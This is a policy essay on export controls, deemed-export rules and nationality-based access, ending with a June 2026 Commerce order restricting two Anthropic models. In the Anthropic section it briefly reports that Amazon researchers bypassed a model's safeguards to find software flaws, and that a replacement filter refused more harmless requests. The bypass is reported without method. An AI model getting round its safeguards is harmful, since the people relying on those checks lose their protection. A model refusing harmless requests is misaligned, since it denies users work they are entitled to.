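That March, researchers in France and at Microsoft announced a weakness called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a user and a website could trick the two into using an export-grade key, even though both supported strong encryption. The attacker could then break the key and read or change their traffic. FREAK depended on mistakes in particular browsers and other programs. In May another team announced Logjam, a similar weakness in the design of the standard itself, which affected about 8 percent of the million most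 popular secure websites. Browser makers and website operators then removed or blocked the old options.

No theft or spying through either weakness has been publicly confirmed, although a successful attack might have left few traces. The researchers demonstrated the danger, and organizations around the world had to repair their systems 15 years after the rule had lost its purpose. Officials had meant export-grade encryption for foreigners, but browsers in the United States could end up using it too, and the vulnerable websites included American government ones.

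The cause was a limit on products, based on their key length and destination. The programmers' nationality made no difference, and neither classification nor need-to-know rules kept them from understanding the risk. A deemed-export rule for employees would not have this effect, because it does not restrict the product's design. The case is better evidence of what happens when companies build a legal restriction into a technical standard. The government could change its regulations in a day, but nobody was responsible for finding and removing the code that companies had written to comply with them.

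### Helping after a launch failure

The dispute over the Loral and Hughes reviews led to a rule that applies to accident investigation. In 2014 the Department of State specified that helping to analyze a launch failure is a defense service regardless of who owns the satellite, where it was built, which department controls it, or whether the helper uses any technical data.

Suppose a French company loses a French-built communications satellite in a launch failure and asks a retired American engineer for advice. The engineer has never worked on the satellite and plans to use only published information. Under the 2014 rule, the engineer still needs the State Department's approval to help. The same requirement applies to help with joining a satellite to its rocket, including planning and work at the launch site.

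Without the broad wording, Commerce, which had let the 1995 failure analysis go to China, could have regained the power to approve such transfers when most commercial satellites returned to its control. The State Department also said that commercial use did not justify lighter rules for rockets. Launching any spacecraft requires equipment in the strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime, because a rocket that can put a satellite in orbit can also carry a warhead.

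The 1996 crash, which destroyed a village, is the clearest example of how access rules can reduce safety. By helping to find the faulty part, the reviewers may have protected people who lived near the launch site, as well as satellites and their insurers. But an engineer cannot explain how to prevent such a crash without also explaining how to make a rocket reach its target.

The licensing rule may have harmed safety, but nobody appears to have traced a later accident to a refused or delayed license for help after a launch failure. American companies that work with allied launch providers can avoid some of the delay by arranging agreements in advance. The rule probably matters most for Chinese rockets, because American engineers have little chance of approval to help with them, but China has since had many successful launches without that help.

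### Accidents and deliberate harm

Supporters of access rules can reply that an accident record leaves out the harm that secrecy is meant to prevent, such as a hostile government building a better missile. In the 1990s, some members of Congress worried that NASA was sharing too much through the space station. *Export Controls* (1999), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined whether NASA was adequately protecting the technology it exported for the station, when the agency also planned to export encryption.

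The Army also had a good reason for caution at Oak Ridge. The plants employed tens of thousands of people, and a German or Soviet agent would have learned a great deal from knowing how much uranium sustains a chain reaction. Workers could not reveal what they did not know, so explaining every hazard fully to all of them could have made the bomb project much easier to spy on.

The strength of this argument depends on how much of the safety information an adversary could use, and whether engineers can separate that part from the rest. At Oak Ridge, the plant's staff needed to understand how neutrons behave in water and in stacks of boxes, but not how Los Alamos intended to set off a bomb. The Europeans had built the ATV themselves, and the space station partners needed to know how to operate it safely near a station they already shared. In both cases, officials could reduce the danger by limiting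 what they disclosed and to whom. Separating the information is much harder after a launch failure, because the cause of the failure is what a missile designer would want to know.

Officials who guard information also have more reason to refuse than to share, because they usually get the blame if it leaks but seldom if someone has an accident for lack of it. Oppenheimer's message to the colonel changed this by making the Army responsible for any accident that followed from its silence. NASA had no similar leverage over the State Department, which did not run the station and would not have had to explain a collision. In December 2006 NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, wrote to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice to ask for relief from the ITAR. Griffin had not received an answer by April 5, when a reporter asked about the request.

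## Whether nationality predicts who leaks

Supporters of nationality rules accept losses in recruitment, and sometimes in safety, because they expect the rules to keep secrets from hostile governments. This makes sense only if citizenship helps an employer judge how likely a person is to leak. From 2004 to 2007, Commerce Department officials, universities and companies argued over whether it does, and the cases of known and alleged leakers provide a rough test.

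### The argument for judging by nationality

The argument for restricting access by nationality has four premises: foreign governments recruit or coerce their own nationals, citizenship is easy to check, excluding people removes their opportunity to leak, and the losses this prevents outweigh the loss of talent.

The evidence on recruitment comes mainly from American counterintelligence officials. *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), the Deemed Export Advisory Committee's review for the Commerce Department, quotes their finding that collectors from a record 108 countries tried to get sensitive American technology in fiscal year 2005. A few countries, including China and Russia, accounted for much of the activity. The officials believed that most foreign students and academics had nothing to do with theft, but that with so many of them, some with access to important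 projects, some technology would inevitably leave the country this way.

The officials also reported that the vast majority of foreigners who tried to steal technology had not come to the United States to do so, and no government had sent them. Once there, these people found they had access to something in demand abroad and took it for money, professional recognition or love of their country. This supports a rule that applies inside the laboratory, because a visa officer cannot detect an intention that a student will form three years later. It also weakens the link to nationality, since money and recognition tempt citizens too. Patriotism is more specific to foreigners, as is pressure on relatives who still live under the foreign government.

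Citizenship is easy to check because employers already see foreign workers' passports and visas. Investigating someone's loyalty takes trained people and often months, and no company could do it for every engineer. But a passport is a crude measure of attachment to a country. The committee compared two British citizens born in Iran, one who grew up there and had only recently become British and one who left soon after birth. The EAR treat both as British.

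The case for excluding people in advance is strongest where leaks are hard to detect, because the government has more reason to prevent leaks it can rarely punish. Someone who learns a manufacturing process can carry it abroad without moving any goods or files. By 2006 the government had brought only one deemed-export violation to trial, and investigators told the committee they normally needed an inside source to prove what a person had learned and intended. But exclusion works only if the person can't learn the same thing elsewhere, and the committee thought enemies could get most scientific and technical knowledge from other countries.

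The last premise compares the harm from leaks with the loss of talent, and nobody has measured either. One leak might outweigh thousands of lost hires if it gave a hostile government a better weapon, but the balance is less clear for ordinary technology. By 2007, non-citizens were earning two-thirds of American engineering doctorates. The committee imagined a foreign PhD who was the best candidate to lead a commercial project with military uses. Barring this person would deprive both the company and the military of the best researcher, and limiting their access would hamper the project. With full access, the researcher could take everything back to their home country.

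### The 2004 report and the birthplace test

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General thought the existing rule was too weak, and its *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004) recommended two main changes.

One proposed rule would have judged foreign nationals by where they were born, whatever citizenship they had acquired since. The EAR went by most recent citizenship, so someone could escape a restriction on one country by becoming a citizen of another. Commerce officials worried in particular about the tens of thousands of people born in China who had become Canadians and faced few restrictions in American laboratories, according to Physics Today's *Proposed export restrictions withdrawn* (2006).

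The other change concerned laboratory equipment. The EAR define the "use" of an item as its operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Commerce read this to mean that information counted as controlled "use" technology only if it covered all six activities. The inspector general wanted any one of them to be enough, which would have meant replacing "and" with "or". The committee later pointed out that Commerce's reading let two people working together learn three activities each, and so learn all six without a license. Under the inspector general's reading, a university might need a license before showing a foreign student how to operate a controlled instrument.

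BIS published both ideas for comment in March 2005. It received 311 responses, and almost all that discussed the birthplace test opposed it, according to AIP's *Commerce Department Withdraws Proposed Deemed Export Regulations* (2006). The opponents included companies and trade associations as well as universities.

### The universities' reply

COGR's *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004), written with the Association of American Universities, had already expressed "grave concern" in July of that year. COGR's president, Phillips (2005), replied more fully in *Comment letter on Department of Commerce recommendations on deemed export controls*, noting that the inspector general had not cited a single improper transfer. Phillips argued that the government already screened foreign researchers when they applied for visas and could classify the small amount of university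 research that posed a real threat.

The lack of examples is a fair objection to a costly new rule, but it does not show that leaks were rare. Counterintelligence officials believed that a significant amount of protected technology left the country each year through foreigners who had learned it in the United States. They blamed the lack of prosecutions on the difficulty of detecting such transfers. Neither side could produce the evidence to settle the matter, because a lack of known cases could mean either that leaks were rare or that they went unnoticed.

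Phillips questioned whether a birthplace test was constitutional and rejected its assumption that people keep a lifelong allegiance to the country where they were born. Universities did not record where their foreign staff and students were born, so the test would also have lost much of the advantage of being easy to check.

Checking equipment would have cost far more. One university reported owning more than 50,000 pieces of equipment that cost over $5,000 each, and someone would have had to work out the export status of each one for every nationality on campus. Several universities each estimated that they would spend up to $5 million at first, then millions of dollars a year. Some expected that close to 6,000 people on one campus could need licenses, about six times as many as BIS handled in a year for the whole country.

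These estimates came from institutions that opposed the change, and Phillips admitted that they could not calculate the number of licenses with any precision. The highest figures were also based on the assumption that any foreign student might learn to use any machine. Even a tenth of the estimate would still have meant 600 applications from a single campus.

BIS withdrew both proposals on May 31, 2006. It concluded that a person's chosen citizenship or residency was better evidence of affiliation than their place of birth. It then appointed the Deemed Export Advisory Committee to review the whole rule.

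### The advisory committee's verdict

Norman Augustine, a retired chief executive of Lockheed Martin, chaired the committee. Its members included university leaders, a former deputy director of the CIA and the head of a company that makes chip-manufacturing equipment. In December 2007 they concluded unanimously that the deemed-export system "no longer effectively serves its intended purpose" and that the government should replace it.

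Employers filed about 900 deemed-export license applications a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved about 85 percent. It returned most of the others because they were incomplete or no license was needed, and refused only 24 in five years. Three companies filed 54 percent of recent applications, which suggested that many employers either did not know about the rule or had found ways to avoid it.

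Employers probably did not apply for people they expected BIS to reject, so the small number of refusals probably understates how much the rule prevented. Most approved licenses carried conditions, typically limits on the technical level of what the employee could learn. BIS took about 40 days over an application in 2007, down from 87 in 2002, not counting time when a case was on hold. The rule therefore worked more through delay, conditions and decisions not to apply than through denial.

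The committee also found that the system did not cover some groups, such as naturalized citizens who later moved back to their native countries. Most of the export violations the committee knew of involved American citizens.

The proposed replacement was a sequence of seven questions:

1. Do the person's loyalties lie with a country of concern? If so, refuse.
2. Is the information classified? If so, refuse.
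3. Does it have a truly significant military use? If so, refuse.
4. Is it readily available outside the United States? If so, require no license.
5. Is the work fundamental research? If so, require no license.
6. Has the employer qualified as a "Trusted Entity"? If so, let it decide for itself.
7. Would releasing the information still do serious harm, and would that outweigh the benefits? Decide case by case.

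The committee wanted "high walls" around small fields, such as parts of nuclear weapons technology, toxic biological agents and cryptography. Nationality would matter less in those fields than it does now, because officials would normally refuse a British applicant as well as a Chinese one. Most foreigners would need no license in other fields. A company or university with a good compliance record that accepted annual audits could become a Trusted Entity and move staff and knowledge among its own sites, including subsidiaries abroad.

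The committee rejected the universities' preferred approach of relying on visas and classification. Visa staff were mostly not equipped to judge fast-changing technology. Classification would have blocked commercial uses, and officials might have applied it too widely.

The loyalty question was the weakest part of the plan. To judge a person's loyalty, officials would consider their country of birth, earlier countries of residence, and past and present activities. The committee thus revived a version of the test that companies, trade associations and universities had opposed two years earlier, although birthplace would now be one factor among several. Approval would become automatic after only 30 days unless officials objected or extended the deadline. The committee had found that most known violators were citizens, but it proposed to question only foreigners' loyalty.

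Businesses had complained that the list of controlled technology was too long, but they were also an obstacle to shortening it. When the government once asked companies to propose their own list, the combined result exceeded 600 pages because no company would accept that its technology wasn't critical.

BIS kept the citizenship test. In February 2011 the GAO reported that the government still needed to improve its controls to prevent unauthorized releases to foreigners, according to *GAO Report GAO-11-354*, a notice from NAFSA, an association for international education.

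### Fuchs and Hall

The Soviet Union got its best information on the atomic bomb from Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos. Fuchs was German by birth and had joined the Communist Party before fleeing to Britain in 1933. He became a British subject in 1942, came to America with the British mission and worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. He confessed in 1950.

Fuchs would count as British under today's EAR test and as German under a birthplace test. Neither would have connected him to the Soviet Union, where he had never been a citizen. A ban on all foreigners would have kept him out of Los Alamos, but it would also have excluded the rest of the British mission, including the explosives experts the laboratory lacked. A thorough investigation of his politics might have done better, but political history is also an unreliable guide, since screening for it might have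 kept out Oppenheimer.

Theodore Hall was born in New York and went to Los Alamos from Harvard at 18, so no nationality rule would have applied to him. He approached Soviet agents himself in 1944, so they did not have to recruit him through family or threats. The United States never charged him, and his spying became widely known only in the 1990s.

Both men acted from political conviction, at a time when communism attracted people of many nationalities. A government that recruits mainly by appealing to its own nationals' patriotism might draw more of its spies from them, so the wartime cases may understate how well nationality would predict leaking today.

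### The case that went to trial

The only deemed-export violation to reach trial by 2006 fits the argument for the rule much better. In 2004 the government prosecuted an American company whose main shareholder was controlled by the Chinese government. The company had trained three Chinese nationals in controlled manufacturing technology without the required licenses. Counterintelligence officials quoted by the Deemed Export Advisory Committee said China learned from this how to make export-controlled products with direct military uses.

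The rule correctly identified the people and the country, but it failed because the company did not apply for a license. The rule relies on employers to keep foreigners out, so it is weakest when, as here, the employer itself has a reason to transfer the technology. The case is therefore as much evidence about ownership as about nationality.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, had worked at the AI company OpenAI since July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced his arrest on October 9, 2026, and a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say the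 company's leaders used the room for confidential discussions and that Alfozan had no authority to enter it.

Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with spying for a government, and no court has convicted him of anything. They allege he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a Saudi AI venture. They also allege that a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the country after his arrest. According to Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), prosecutors have not said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. His lawyers say he booked his own flight home, for paternity leave, more than two weeks before the alleged installation.

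Judge Alex Tse first refused to release Alfozan, then on November 24 granted release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. A hearing was due on December 3.

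Even if every allegation against Alfozan is true, the deemed-export rule would not have stopped him, because he has been a permanent resident since 2020 and the law treats him like a citizen for export purposes. Only a stricter rule that excluded green-card holders would have kept him from the job, and perhaps not for long, because he had a naturalization interview scheduled for November. For most jobs, such a rule would also conflict with the ban on citizenship discrimination.

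The allegations support the premise that governments pursue their own nationals. If prosecutors are right, a Saudi royal was still trying to recruit Alfozan after he had spent 15 years in the United States. The allegations also suggest that a green card doesn't reliably separate people a foreign government can reach from people it can't.

The charge concerns a hidden microphone, which could have recorded secrets that Alfozan's work never gave him. Limits on whom a company may teach do not prevent such recording. Staff who searched the room and cameras that covered it were more useful. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reported that OpenAI had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken source code, customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

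The table applies three versions of a nationality rule to these cases, as if each had been in force at the time.

| | Most recent citizenship, as in the EAR | Birthplace | Citizens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Treated as British | Treated as German | Excluded, with the rest of the British mission |
| Theodore Hall | Full access | Full access | Full access |
| Three Chinese trainees | License required, but the company did not apply | Same | Excluded, if the company obeyed |
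| Abdulrahman Alfozan (charged, not convicted) | Full access as a green-card holder | Full access, if green-card holders stayed exempt | Excluded until naturalized |

### Counting leakers

Famous cases are a poor sample, and counts of violations can also mislead. The committee's finding that most known export violations involved citizens shows only that a rule limited to foreigners would miss most of them. The committee gave no figures, and it counted export violations of every kind, including illegal shipments of goods. Citizens also make up most of the people who handle American exports, so they could commit most violations even if each foreigner were more likely to commit one.

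In a hypothetical laboratory with 900 citizens and 100 foreigners, 6 of the citizens and 4 of the foreigners leak something. Most of the leakers are citizens, but a foreigner is six times as likely to leak. Excluding all foreigners would prevent 4 of the 10 leaks, but it would also exclude 96 people who would have leaked nothing. Nationality can therefore predict leaking and still be a bad basis for exclusion. The decision also depends on how much damage each leak does and how easily the laboratory could replace the 96.

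Counts of actual cases rarely include the number of people who had access, which is needed to calculate a rate. Who gets caught also depends on whom investigators watch, so if they concentrate on Chinese scientists, they will find more violations among them. Counts of classic espionage have the opposite bias, because most people with access to classified information are citizens. Foreigners who go home and use what they openly learned may never appear in a count, and may have broken no law.

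The Defense Security Service, which helped protect secrets at defense companies, counted the methods that foreign collectors used. In its 2006 report, 34 percent of cases were simple requests for information and 32 percent were attempts to buy controlled technology. Another 5 percent involved exploiting visits to the United States, and 1 percent involved using foreign employees. These figures suggest that exporters should worry more about emails from strangers than about their own foreign engineers, but they may undercount employees, because a company can easily notice a suspicious email while an employee who memorizes a process may attract no attention. The figures also don't show how much collectors gained from each method.

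### Foreign visitors at the weapons laboratories

The weapons laboratories had many foreign visitors and unusually close scrutiny. In 1998, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia received about 6,400 foreigners as visitors or on longer assignments, including about 1,800 from countries the government considered sensitive. Laboratory staff also made about 5,800 official trips abroad.

After the W88 scandal, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reported in *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) that it knew of no study of recent espionage that had identified scientific exchange with foreign visitors or employees as the source of lost classified information. The committee warned that concentrating on foreigners could waste effort and leave the real source undiscovered.

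The committee as a whole had not seen the classified assessments, so it could not judge the risk independently. Its finding also applies to a setting where foreigners worked in open areas and almost none could reach classified material. The finding is good evidence that thousands of foreigners can work near secrets without causing known losses if the secrets are kept well separated from them. It cannot show what would happen if foreigners worked directly with secret information, as engineers at private companies often do.

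The committee recommended defining precisely what to protect and training staff to know where the boundary lay. It compared the laboratories to chip companies, which share research on materials but keep the design and manufacture of particular chips secret. Such a boundary applies to citizens as well as foreigners, but staff can still cross it, as Wen Ho Lee did with the weapons codes.

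## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law for the first time to decide who could use an AI model. The order lasted 18 days and covered two new models from Anthropic, a San Francisco company. It applied to foreign customers around the world and to foreign engineers on the company's staff.

### Three letters in eighteen days

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that wanted to find and repair flaws in their software. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly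 ruled out mandatory licensing.

On June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed an "individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of the two models, including a deemed export, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). The requirement covered every foreign person, so Anthropic could not let even its foreign employees in California use the models without a license. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to the Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, carried by the Miami Herald (2026).

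The order was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell a named company that it needs a license for specified exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

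The order still allowed Americans and green-card holders to use both models. But Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people over the internet, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It had about 90 minutes to comply, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, it exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not mention Fable 5. On paper, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could therefore use Mythos 5 without a license for four days while still needing one for Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards.

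In the third letter, on June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, including for deemed exports (Baran 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that had represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the order.

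| | What the letters allowed | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Only US persons could use either model without a license | Switched off both models for all users |
| June 26 | Approved partners and Anthropic's staff could use Mythos 5, whatever their nationality | Began restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations |
| June 30 | Anyone could use either model without an export license | Restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1 |

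Individual licenses could not have helped Anthropic's staff in that time if BIS still took about 40 days to process each one, as it did in 2007. Nobody appears to have reported whether Anthropic applied for any.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might gain access to the models, but he gave no details. The immediate cause of the order was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws.

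Officials added other reasons in the following days and weeks. One told Axios that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the weakness and that the administration had acted reluctantly.

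Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing one unnamed source, that the White House also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision followed the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

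None of these reasons concerned Anthropic's foreign employees, and no official publicly accused any of them of leaking. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards would be as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. Chinese access better justified a nationality rule, but not one that covered British engineers in San Francisco. Congress had similarly restricted satellite work with nearly every country in response to Loral's advice to a Chinese company.

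In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the reported weakness narrow and said that other public models could find the same flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially stop all new releases. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

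During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic said researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Some observers suspected the order was retaliation. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. No one has reported Commerce sending a similar letter to Anthropic's rivals, but on June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request (Wingrove and Metz,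 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

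Lawyers had several doubts about applying these powers to an AI model, including whether a model is something the EAR control. Technology under the EAR has to be needed for some other item, and Lutnick did not name one. Mayer Brown wrote that if the models themselves were the controlled technology, this was the first time Commerce had gone beyond a model's weights or source code.

A second doubt was whether using a model releases anything. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question over the internet gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. This is more like running a program than reading its source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares it to object code, which the deemed-export rule doesn't cover.

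BIS had taken a similar view of cloud computing. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The House of Representatives apparently also believed that BIS lacked the power to control remote access, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to it.

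The government could reply that a model's answers reveal part of the model. In distillation, developers train one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions, and Anthropic had complained that Chinese laboratories did this with its models. *Harvard Law Review* finds the argument weak, because programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough work, and the EAR do not treat that possibility as a release.

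In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government had a plausible case on other grounds. An answer that explains how to build a cyberweapon might be controlled technology, and the user certainly receives it. But Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole, including answers about cooking and tax law. To justify that, Rozenshtein wrote, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, which was in dispute.

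The order was also much broader than the rules it relied on. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, and whether an ordinary deemed export needs a license depends on the foreign person's country. Lutnick's order did not distinguish between countries, so Canadian and Chinese engineers needed the same license. Mayer Brown called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

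The legal case for applying the order to some of Anthropic's staff was stronger than the case for applying it to customers. Some employees work directly with model weights, and according to both Rozenshtein and *Harvard Law Review*, giving a foreign person access to the weights probably does release technology. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for the people to whom its stated reasons applied least. A foreign employee who only used Fable 5 to write code or draft emails was legally in much the same position as a customer.

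Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked about the procedure in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), released by the office of Representative Sam Liccardo. They asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the 2018 act requires before the government names an emerging technology, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. Kessler later confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was required. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy take part in decisions on ordinary license applications.

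### The January 2025 rule on weights

The Biden administration had tried a narrower control. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, put the weights of certain advanced models on the Commerce Control List but did not control the use of those models. Most customers would not have noticed such a rule, because the weights of a model offered over the internet stay on the company's servers.

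A control on weights mainly affects people who can access the files, including foreign engineers who train a model or maintain the systems that run it. By Rozenshtein's reasoning, such a control could be nearly as serious for those engineers as the June 2026 order, though it would not affect foreign colleagues who only used the finished model. Nobody found out how the 2025 rule would have worked for foreign staff, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation, and stopped enforcing it. Thirteen months later, the same administration imposed a wider control on two models by letter.

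### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic had gone to court over the Pentagon's blacklisting, but it negotiated with Commerce over the export order. Its customer Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the order canceled, The Next Web (2026) reported.

Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its product around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that Commerce had gone beyond the 2018 act, because letting someone use a model remotely does not release technology. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from controls under the emergency-powers law that presidents use for sanctions. Bernstein, Karn and Junger made a similar argument in the 1990s, when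 they said the government was licensing speech.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. In Bernstein's case, too, the government loosened its policy before a court reached a final decision, but by then several judges had examined the rules. No judge ruled in Legion's case, so Commerce could send the same letter to another company with the same questions still unanswered.

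### What happened inside the company

The order's effect on Anthropic's staff is mostly unknown. The order did not cover green-card holders, although some early news reports said that only US citizens could keep access. A rumor spread that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known Slovak-born researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, could not use the models. The body of IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* corrected the rumor, since Karpathy has a green card. Anthropic declined to confirm details about individual employees.

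Anthropic has not published how many people the order covered. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved H-1B visas for 219 Anthropic workers between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That number is a poor estimate of how many people the order covered, because some of those workers may have left or obtained green cards, and it omits people on other visas and staff in offices abroad.

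Anthropic wrote that it had removed access "for all users" but did not make clear whether its American employees could still use the models internally. NDTV, retelling a New York Times report, wrote that managers' explanations to staff changed several times and that nearly a week later many workers still did not know why the government had acted.

Nobody appears to have reported that any research project stopped or that anyone resigned because of the order. Lutnick had named only two models, and Anthropic's staff could still use the older ones. The restriction on Mythos 5 lasted two weeks for foreign employees, which is little time for a project to fail or for an engineer on a work visa to find another job. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that many Chinese-born researchers would return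 to China. No published count has tested this prediction. Anyone who left later could have had several reasons, as the scientists who left Los Alamos did.

Rozenshtein had warned that the order might lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the weakness that worried the government. The company finished the repair, a new filter, while the order was still in force. Outsiders cannot tell whether the work would have been quicker with everyone present.

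Anthropic updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, and that change outlasted the order, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). If the company can sort its users by nationality, it can comply with a future order by blocking only foreign nationals. American customers would then have less reason to complain, and the government might find it easier to keep such an order in force.

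### The push to bar foreign staff

Before the dispute with Anthropic, some officials had floated barring foreign employees of American laboratories from the most advanced models. Companies objected, and the June 2 executive order did not include the idea. This account comes from The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, as summarized in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). The officials' names and the text of any proposal are not public.

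The June 12 letter made companies worry that the idea had returned. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), drawing partly on The Information, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that weekend that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, pointed out that foreigners work on advanced models at all the major laboratories, and wrote that developing such models could become illegal if the government applied the order to every company.

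Another part of the administration's policy was based on the assumption that foreign staff would stay. About a week before the letter, the president had issued a memorandum directing the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their best models, including by helping to vet personnel.

Pressure for restrictions also came from outside the government. In October Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger AI safeguards, published a platform calling for export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). The same month, prosecutors charged the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room, although the June order would not have applied to him because he had a green card.

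### Where policy stood in December 2026

By early December the government appeared to have published no general rule on foreign employees' access to advanced models, but it had kept that option open. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate with the review process in the June executive order. That process was officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, argued in August that it worked as a licensing system without a law authorizing it. In mid-October the administration still had not released the framework, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026).

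A laboratory therefore could not look up which models its foreign engineers might suddenly need a license to use, whereas satellite companies after 1999 had a published list, though universities found it vague.

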